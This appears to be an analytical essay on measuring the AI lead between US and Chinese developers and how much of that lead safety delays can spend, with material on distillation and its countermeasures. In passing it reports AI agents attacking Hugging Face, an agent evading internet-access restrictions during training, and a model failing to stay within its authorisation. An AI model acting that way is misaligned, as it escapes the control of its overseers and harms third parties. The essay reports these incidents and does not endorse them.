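A developer can raise its score on a well-known test without becoming much more capable in general. Many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter about AI models. The article treats this as standard industry practice and the resulting scores as genuine, but says GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder on the public tests. Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap may therefore be too small.

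The measured gap for GLM-5.2 varies by months depending on the test. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May 2026. That would put GLM-5.2 between three weeks and two months behind. CAISI then gave it a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language and found it significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. By that test, the gap in software engineering was more than four months.

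Easy tests hide the gap between competitors. On one set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When every model gets nearly everything right, the scores can't show which developer is ahead or by how many months. An index that includes many such tests will make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

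### Differences between fields

A single figure for the gap also averages over fields in which the follower may be close or far behind. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind in that field, compared with six overall. A government worried about attacks on its power grid should use the cyber figure, because the overall figure would lead it to expect two more months than it has. A company that sells coding tools needs the gap in software engineering, preferably measured on tests its rivals haven't seen.

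### Changes to the index

A gap between competitors can change because an index has changed its method. In August 2026, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By November, Tom's Hardware reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The gap appeared to have grown from 3 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be 13 points worse than the model it updates, so the new method must account for much of the change.

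Smaller revisions matter too. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as new models and tests arrive. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1 in the data for Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, which put it two months behind the frontier. In the September data it scores 152.6, a level American rivals had passed in November 2025, which puts it 4.6 months behind at release. Epoch AI says that such revisions rarely change the ranking much, but they can change a gap by more than the delay a safety measure causes. The scores being compared should therefore always come from the same edition of an index.

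### Who counts as the leader

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A company that adopts a two-month safety measure while its model is in first place should therefore expect another model to overtake it before the measure ends.

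The model that overtakes a company's leading model may well be another of its own. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counts every change of top model, even when both models come from the same company. In Epoch's September data, first place passed from one company to another only nine times in that period. The other eight times, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. OpenAI held first place for all but 39 days between September 2024 and June 2026, and Google held it for those 39 days, in two separate periods.

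Many of these changes are also too small to be sure of. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new leader, even when the confidence intervals overlap. Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, which is about three weeks of progress. The two models count as equal under the one-point rule that Epoch AI uses to compare countries.

A current lead is also hard to measure because its length becomes clear only once somebody catches up. On 1 September, 84 days after Claude Fable 5's release, no other company had matched the model's score. Anthropic was therefore at least 84 days ahead on the published scores, or level with OpenAI if one ignores differences of less than a point.

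Saying that a company had the highest public score on a given index on a given date is therefore safer than calling it "the leader". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each a close follower of the other with respect to any safety measure that would delay the company adopting it by more than a few weeks.

### Stating the gap as a range

A usable statement of a gap includes the date, the measure, whether unreleased models count, and a low and a high figure. For example, on 16 July 2026 China trailed the United States by 4.4 months on the Epoch index, with a range of 2.8 to 7.1, counting released models only. The next step is to subtract the frontier delay from each figure. The table shows the results for three delays, assuming that every American developer accepts the delay and Chinese developers don't change speed.

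| Frontier delay | Margin if the gap is 2.8 months | If 4.4 months | If 7.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 months | −0.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 8 months | −5.2 | −3.6 | −0.9 |

The United States keeps its lead with a one-month delay and loses it with an eight-month delay, wherever the true gap lies in the range, so a more precise measurement wouldn't change either answer. With a three-month delay, the answer depends on the true gap, so it is worth getting better evidence, such as private tests or access to unreleased models.

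Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models raises the range to 4.8 to 9.1 months. The three-month delay then leaves the United States at least 1.8 months ahead. The eight-month delay, which looked certain to lose the lead, now leaves a margin of −3.2 to 1.1 months.

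## How much of a lead can be spent on safety

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run can be compared with the lead it reduces, because the company's chief executive, Amodei, has described both. In the passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a few months means three, a six-week delay uses up 46% of a lead over an American rival. Lifland converts the six weeks into a delay of two or three days to dangerous capabilities, which makes the lost time look trivial.

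| Length of the delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, by the calendar | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Two to three days, by Lifland's estimate | About 3% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

### Two readings of six weeks

The calendar figures overstate how much of its lead Anthropic loses, because they assume it makes no progress for six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, though by no means all, of the lost time. The shares of a six- or 12-month lead also describe only Anthropic's own lead over Chinese developers. The American lead hardly shrinks if OpenAI is as close to Anthropic as it was in the summer.

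In other ways, the calendar figures are too low. Amodei's leads are upper limits, and real ones can be much shorter. Claude Fable 5 took the top score on Epoch AI's index 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro did, and a six-week delay would use up 89% of that lead. Six weeks is also a minimum, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to an Associated Press report, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to the same report, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that made no progress for six weeks would give up about as much progress as it made in 12 weeks the year before.

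Lifland's estimate of two or three days leaves out the delay to the next Claude model, which could still reach customers weeks late. It also covers only the postponed run, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was taking other costly steps. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. These transfers slow Anthropic's ongoing work, so the delay grows over time. If they slowed its progress by, say, 5%, they would set it back 18 days over a year, at least six times as much as the postponed run. The company's 14-day waiting period also sets it back more than the postponed run does. Lifland's median delays of two and four weeks would use up 15% and 31% of a three-month lead.

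The value of the delay to Anthropic depends on the kind of safety work. The company needs good security before it has new weights to protect, so its security team gains the full six weeks, while Lifland estimates that the company loses only two or three days of its lead. Researchers who must solve an alignment problem before dangerous capabilities arrive gain only those two or three days. If the estimate is right, the delay is well worth it for securing the weights but gives alignment researchers almost no useful extra time.

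### How much margin has to remain

Someone has to decide how much of a lead must remain before these percentages can be used to judge whether Anthropic, or the United States, could have delayed longer without losing too much of its lead.

Amodei's answer dates from a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American developers with its R1 model. He imagined that the United States was two years ahead and said it could use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he argued, Americans would have no good options, because they would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. A country can gain a lead by speeding up, but Amodei admitted that this leaves it less time to be careful. He therefore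 favoured export controls on chips, which widen the gap by slowing the rival.

In September 2026 he turned the example into a limit, warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead (quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the institute GovAI). He wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to leave room for pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he supports: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. By November he considered the American lead large enough for reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

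These statements allow very different delays. In the 2025 example, the United States uses a quarter of its lead for safety and keeps the other 18 months. Under the 2026 limit, it could use the whole lead.

| Rule | Delay allowed with a 7-month lead | With a 12-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 18 months in reserve | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Spend a quarter | 1.75 months | 3 months | 6 months |
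| Spend the whole lead | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |

An 18-month reserve is longer than any recent estimate of the American lead, so a government that insisted on keeping one could not slow down at all. Amodei was only giving an example, and it may be fairer to apply his proportion, a quarter of the lead, than his 18-month reserve. A quarter of a seven-month lead is about seven and a half weeks, slightly longer than the delay Anthropic chose.

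Amodei's approach has the advantage of not depending on Chinese goodwill. If export controls add three months to the lead, American developers can spend them on safety and be no worse off than before. But the lead looks too short for his purposes. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. A year is already the top of the range he gives for the lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could no longer learn from American ones, so even preventing that learning entirely would provide little more than one of the two years.

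An agreement with China, the last of Amodei's three steps, could supply the rest, but his efforts to widen the lead may make that agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds the same tension in the essay, which devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

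President Trump would not give up any of the US lead for safety. He answered calls for a slowdown by saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind, and he worried that heavy regulation would hand the market to China.

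The best argument for this position is that keeping its full lead protects a country that has misjudged how far ahead it is. The figures for July 2026 did not show whether the American lead over China would survive a three-month delay, and a government facing that uncertainty has a reason to keep every month. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, strengthens the argument. If it makes progress much faster, whoever reaches it first could turn a lead of a few weeks into one of many months.

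But this reasoning would rule out any delay, however long the lead, unless safety work were also worth something. Trump seems to think it is worth little, since he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. Anyone who sees a real chance that a developer could lose control of its own system has to weigh that against the danger of coming second, because a country that wins the race and then loses control of the system has gained nothing. Even if every month counts, the loss should be measured by how long the frontier is delayed. If Lifland is right, a six-week postponement would delay it by two or three days.

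Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, writes that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If it takes five years, a seven-month lead covers 12% of that time, and a government that doubled the lead would cover only 23%. On these numbers, it hardly matters whether a developer spends a quarter of the lead or all of it, because even the whole lead is far shorter than the time needed.

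Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

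A pause uses up the lead before anyone knows whether there will be an agreement. If talks lasted six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, leaving the United States almost no room to go slowly. A shorter pause would preserve more of the fallback but send a weaker signal. Whether a pause is worth the risk depends on how likely China is to agree. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he was relatively skeptical of cooperation but thought the United States should try.

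Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Several of them had said that stricter export controls would widen the lead and make the country more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer. Qian writes that in practice the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". That condition can never be met, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

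Qian thinks the cause is partly psychological. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones on tests, but people suspect that China has a hidden advantage that the tests don't measure. One candidate is talent, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips to make use of it. A third is data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian concludes that these advantages would not matter much over the likely length of a slowdown.

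A government can still reasonably hold back some of its lead in case its measurements are wrong, but it can say how much. In July 2026 the central estimate of the American lead was 4.4 months and the low estimate was 2.8, so a reserve against that error would have been 1.6 months. Anyone who wants a larger reserve needs another reason, such as the time it would take to respond to an unexpected Chinese breakthrough, and can estimate that in months too.

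### What the disagreement rests on

A further month of delay is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of disaster × harm of a disaster > rise in the chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

For example, if spending a month of the lead on safety lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by four, it is worthwhile only if a disaster would be more than four times as bad as losing the lead.

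Trump and Bessent treat losing the race as about the worst harm possible, and Trump doubts that there is much of a disaster to prevent. Amodei takes both losing and disaster seriously, which is why he puts so much effort into reducing the chance of losing the lead. Lifland disagrees with him mostly about how much an extra month improves safety. If alignment needs many years, one month helps little by itself, and even a year may not be enough unless more years follow. Qian's argument concerns the chance of losing. Giving up one month seems to carry almost no risk if you trust a measured lead of seven months, but someone who suspects a hidden Chinese advantage will see a risk in giving up even a week.

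Better tests could settle the argument about the gap, and progress in alignment research could narrow the range of guesses about how long it needs. The value of being first is harder to study in advance, but it is probably lower for companies than for states. First place on Epoch AI's index passed between companies nine times in little more than two years, so a company that loses it has a fair chance of getting it back. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can raise safety standards elsewhere from second or joint first place, as Amodei concedes, it has less reason to race for the lead, especially as its racing encourages others to race too.

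### Company policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic has made its safety obligations depend on its position in the AI race. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

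The change makes sense because a company that pauses alone when a rival is three weeks behind will probably lose its lead, and the rival may be less careful. But it also removes the obligation to pause when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Whether the policy requires a pause also depends on how the lead is measured. On 1 September, Anthropic could have counted itself either at least 84 days ahead of OpenAI or level with it, and a company that doesn't want to pause has a reason to prefer the second count.

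Anthropic made another conditional promise in June 2026, offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival was bound to refuse. The delay in November didn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to end it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also refer to competitors in their safety frameworks. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These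 provisions depend on how careful other developers are, so a company could invoke them whether it was a year ahead or a year behind. OpenAI's provision may have changed since. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July.

### The pauses and releases of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of control. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had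 also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic says no incident caused its own delay in November. It kept selling new models in the meantime. Tech Trenches points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. However, Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

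Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scathing response to Amodei's second essay. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

These events are poor evidence for either the theory that a lead makes a company more cautious or the theory that a close rival makes it less so, because they can be read to fit both. On one reading, the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, had enough of a lead to slow down and did, while Google, which had been 5.3 months behind the frontier in August, used the chance to catch up. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also each other's closest followers, so measured by their lead over the nearest rival, they had the least room to pause of any developers near the frontier.

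Each company also had other reasons to act. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, and might have paused whatever its position in the race. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a public offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Karpf (2026) had observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A reputation for caution could help Anthropic with investors and regulators, even if its concern is sincere. But the timing doesn't prove that the offering caused the delay, since Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October.

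Google's releases don't show that it rejected pacing. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. A company can release finished models while postponing the training of the next one, as Anthropic did. Google could have postponed a training run without outsiders knowing, because a pause becomes public only if the company discloses it or somebody leaks it. A list of known pauses therefore leaves out any company that slowed down quietly.

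Test scores can't supply this missing information, because even if Anthropic lost the full six weeks, the loss would amount to only about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score.

A better test would follow one company as its lead changed and compare its decisions about the same kind of safety measure. Anthropic comes closest. It held its Mythos-class models back from general release for about four months in the spring, when Amodei thought it had a lead of several months. It postponed pretraining for six weeks in the autumn, when he described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The longer delay coincided with what may have been the longer lead. But delaying a release affects the frontier so differently from delaying a training run that the four-month delay may have given up less capability than the six-week one.

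### The revenue a leader puts at risk

A company with months to spare may still be reluctant to use them, because the leader often has the most revenue to lose. Suppose one company earns $5 billion a month and a smaller rival earns $500 million, and a delayed model costs each of them a tenth of its sales for two months. The leader loses $1 billion and the rival $100 million. Both lose the same share, but the leader may have ordered chips years ahead because it expected its sales to keep growing, and it has to pay for them even if the model is late. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue. According to Karpf, it also had a lot to protect, with two profitable quarters in a row and a potential market that it estimated at more than $30 trillion.

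A long lead also reduces the revenue a company risks by delaying a model. If a company is six months ahead and delays its next model by two, its customers still can't find anything better elsewhere, so the delay mostly postpones sales. If its rival is only three weeks behind, customers can switch during the delay, and some of them won't come back. The risk of losing revenue therefore makes the length of a lead more important. For a state, it also matters where the customers would go. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money if they slow down, but argues that Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain that money.

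Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the November delay, WPXI reports. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy it, so the rise can't show how investors valued the six-week delay.

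## What changes when followers learn from the leader

Subtracting a delay from a lead gives the remaining lead only if the follower keeps its pace when the leader slows. But a follower that gets part of its progress from the leader may slow down too, because it has less to learn from. ChinaTalk calls this dependence drafting, after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider. In AI, drafting means using the leader's outputs, published methods, cheaper data or stolen secrets to keep up at lower cost.

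### How followers draft

Distillation is the best-documented way for followers to learn from a leader. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them, which spares it much of an expensive stage of training. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can collect the solutions that American models found by trial and error without paying for the failed attempts.

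CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, says followers can also use a stronger model to clean their existing data or grade the attempts of a model in training. Grading matters most for tasks with no simple answer to check, such as translating a whole program into another programming language. Followers also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during what it describes as a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other Chinese developers can then learn from MiniMax's models, so blocking one company doesn't stop the gains from spreading.

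How much a follower gains depends on the size of its own model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models of different sizes distilled from DeepSeek's R1. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A shortage of chips therefore limits distillation too, because a follower that lacks the chips for a large model gains less from distilling the leader's.

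Followers also copy methods. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Methods can spread even when a company keeps the details secret. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed little about how it built its first reasoning model, o1, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Copying also happens in the other direction. After R1's release, Meta reportedly assembled teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

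Followers that wait also pay less for training materials. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises), which suppliers often sell far more cheaply a few months later. In ChinaTalk's example, a follower that waits until the price has fallen to a tenth of the original gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else.

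Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but others move to the companies with the most compute. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so job changes probably help China less than they help a rival American company.

Finally, followers can steal the leader's work. Toner (2026) warned the US Senate that cyber intrusions and insiders could give Chinese companies algorithmic secrets, training data and the models themselves. A follower that steals a model's weights has the finished model and doesn't need to imitate it. IFP writes that American companies can't currently prevent such thefts by well-resourced state-backed attackers.

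### The estimate of 13 to 14 months

In December 2026, ChinaTalk concluded that China would trail the United States by 13 to 14 months if it couldn't draft at all. IFP had estimated, from scarce evidence such as the R1 experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American compute should produce, leaving roughly the seven-month gap seen in practice. ChinaTalk suspects that the other drafting channels recover a little more.

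These estimates fit together less well once we count models that companies haven't released. The author adds two months for these, which brings the American lead to nine months. If drafting saves China 6.5 months, China would trail by 15.5 months without it. But if compute supports a lead of only 13 months, drafting can explain a reduction of only four months.

Other estimates of the American lead without distillation range from less than a year to 15 months. IFP's report on automated AI research gives the United States a tenfold advantage in compute and a lead of about eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven. At 3.25 months per doubling, however, a tenfold advantage is worth only about 11 months, not 15. The companies behind the industry estimate also have an interest in a high figure, since they want the government's help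 against distillation. Saif Khan, a researcher cited by Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but the article puts the gap at three to six months, so even then it would be less than a year.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how much compute distillation saves. It weakly guesses that a follower needs several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. A gain of 6.5 months is worth a fourfold increase in compute, which falls within that guess. But the savings differ greatly between tests. In the R1 experiments, they were several-fold on science questions and more than a hundredfold on mathematics.

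A direct measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data or the original model. The 13 to 14 months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much drafting matters, but it can't show whether a particular delay of two or three months is safe.

### How long a lead would last

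We can use these figures to set rough bounds on how long the United States would stay ahead if every American developer stopped improving its models today, including unreleased ones. These bounds are not a forecast. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, they would reach the present American level in about seven months. If they slowed to the pace their own compute supports, they would need up to 13 or 14 months.

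The longer time assumes that copying has given Chinese developers no lasting head start. They would spend the first six or seven months working out for themselves what they had copied before moving beyond their present level. In practice they would keep the models they have already trained, so parity would probably come sooner.

Both bounds also assume that Chinese compute keeps growing as before, and that followers make the remaining progress as fast as the leader once did. If China lost its rented chips, it could need more than 14 months. If American companies are really nine months ahead, even a follower that kept its pace would need nine months.

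For a partial slowdown, suppose that some share of the follower's progress depends on the leader, and that this share slows in proportion to the leader. Then:

months until parity = gap ÷ [(1 − drafted share) × leader's slowdown]

The table applies this to a seven-month lead.

| Leader's slowdown | Follower keeps its pace | A quarter of its progress is drafted | Half is drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
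| 20% | 35 months | 47 months | 70 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| 100% (a full stop) | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |

Nobody has measured the drafted share. Half is a convenient high-end assumption because, for a full stop, it gives about the same answer as the estimate of 13 to 14 months. If half is right, a leader could run at half speed for more than two years before losing a seven-month lead, twice as long as the simple comparison suggests.

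A follower that reaches parity won't necessarily overtake the leader, because once it has matched the best available model, it has nothing better to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude might keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead.

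### Slower development or later release

A leader that slows development loses some of its lead, even if the follower slows too. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to erase a chunk of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. The AI Futures Project points out that slower development would also leave Chinese companies with less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

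A leader that delays only public release keeps improving its models internally. Suppose American companies used to release every model immediately and now hold each one for six months. If Chinese developers keep their pace, they stay seven months behind the best American models but are only one month behind the best public ones. If they depend so heavily on public models that they always trail those by seven months, they fall 13 months behind the best American models.

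| American release policy | True gap | Gap between public models |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month hold, Chinese developers keep their pace | 7 months | 1 month |
| Six-month hold, Chinese developers stay seven months behind public models | 13 months | 7 months |

Releasing a model later can therefore preserve or even widen a lead, as ChinaTalk argues, although customers may see the gap narrow. The extra months let a company test the model and prepare defences before outsiders can misuse it. But a dangerous capability still appears inside the company on the original date, and the company can use the model to build its successors. Someone who worries mainly about criminals using AI should value a release delay highly, but it does much less for someone who worries that developers will lose control of their own systems.

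### Would followers really slow down?

The argument's main weakness is that a slowdown doesn't remove the models already on sale. A follower seven months behind could go on learning from them until it had nearly caught up. Epoch AI notes that a follower that copies a new method still needs perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader normally gains more ground. A leader that had stopped would gain none, which would make it easier to catch. The follower's dependence on the leader may therefore do little to slow it in the first months after a stop, and a cautious planner should use the seven-month figure unless the leader also restricts access to its existing models.

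Defences against distillation may already have reduced drafting. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much material gets out, not how much more slowly Chinese models improve.

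There are some signs that the safeguards are having an effect. In November 2026, a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited an unnamed source who said the safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Another source said they had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling from Google and Meta models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains, which it credits to changes in the model's design.

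New American restrictions on rented chips took effect on 19 November, so it will now be harder to tell what is slowing Chinese companies. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the chip restrictions and the blocking of distillation to act at different times. In his view, blocking distillation affects the later stages of training first and so delays updates to existing models, while losing chips matters more for the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

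Distillers also have ways around the defences. According to ChinaTalk, some resellers who offer access to Claude through proxies abroad also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning protects coding skills least, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A follower can train on those actions and use the tests to check the results.

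If the defences against distillation hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then slow Chinese developers less, because they would be learning less from American models. A government that plans with a 13-month lead because distillation has ended should therefore also assume that Chinese developers will keep their pace during an American slowdown. Hindustan Times reports that the defences might also cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue.

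Followers can also innovate. Chan told a congressional committee about a DeepSeek design that reduces the compute and memory a model needs, which Z.ai and other Chinese companies have adopted. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from its own reinforcement learning. Beren thinks that Chinese experts could supply equally good data and that companies distil mainly because it is much cheaper. CNAS, however, considers China's industry for expert data and training environments still underdeveloped.

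Both could be right at different times. A follower that lost access to American models might slow down for some months, then recover as it found or paid for substitutes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits of distillation are very uneven and are largest for companies that don't yet have their own way to train a particular skill. The follower would therefore lose most in those skills and perhaps little elsewhere. But it is unlikely to make up for all of the loss by innovating faster than the leader. According to Epoch AI, companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with more chips can test more ideas.

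Theft is a threat even when a company releases nothing. IFP expects foreign governments to prioritise stealing any model that could fully automate AI research, because they could use it to train their own. Keeping such a model private would then protect the company's lead only to the extent that the company could prevent theft. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale data centre for running models securely. That is little more than 1% of the $25 billion that a model such as GPT-6 might cost to train, so a company that slows down to protect its lead should probably pay for the security too.

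### Why the source of a lead matters

Leaders that are equally far ahead can face different risks from the same delay, depending on where their leads came from. Suppose three developers each lead by seven months and accept a three-month delay while their followers keep their pace. All three are then four months ahead, but their prospects can still differ.

A developer that leads because it has more compute still has its chips after the delay. When it resumes, it can train larger models and run more experiments than its follower, so it may make up the lost months. This kind of lead is safest if the follower can't get chips elsewhere. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute but only a tenfold advantage in access to it, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips.

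A developer that leads because of a secret method might lose all four remaining months at once if the secret gets out. A longer delay gives spies and departing employees more time to reveal it. Releasing a product can also shorten the lead by showing that the method works, as o1 did.

A developer that leads only because it started earlier has no such advantage to help it rebuild its lead. If its follower now works equally fast, the lead stays at four months after the delay. Another three-month delay would reduce it to one month.

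Arbel and Tokson compare AI with stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips. Leads in those two technologies have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, large investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Much AI knowledge spreads more easily, and Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 moved the contest from chips towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. But the American lead persisted after o1, which suggests that compute still mattered.

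Most leads have several sources. The American lead over China seems to rest largely on compute, so the United States has a fair chance of rebuilding it after a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a great deal of compute, so a lead of a few weeks between them is more likely to come from timing or methods. If Anthropic lost first place to OpenAI, it couldn't count on compute alone to regain it.

### When followers copy safety methods

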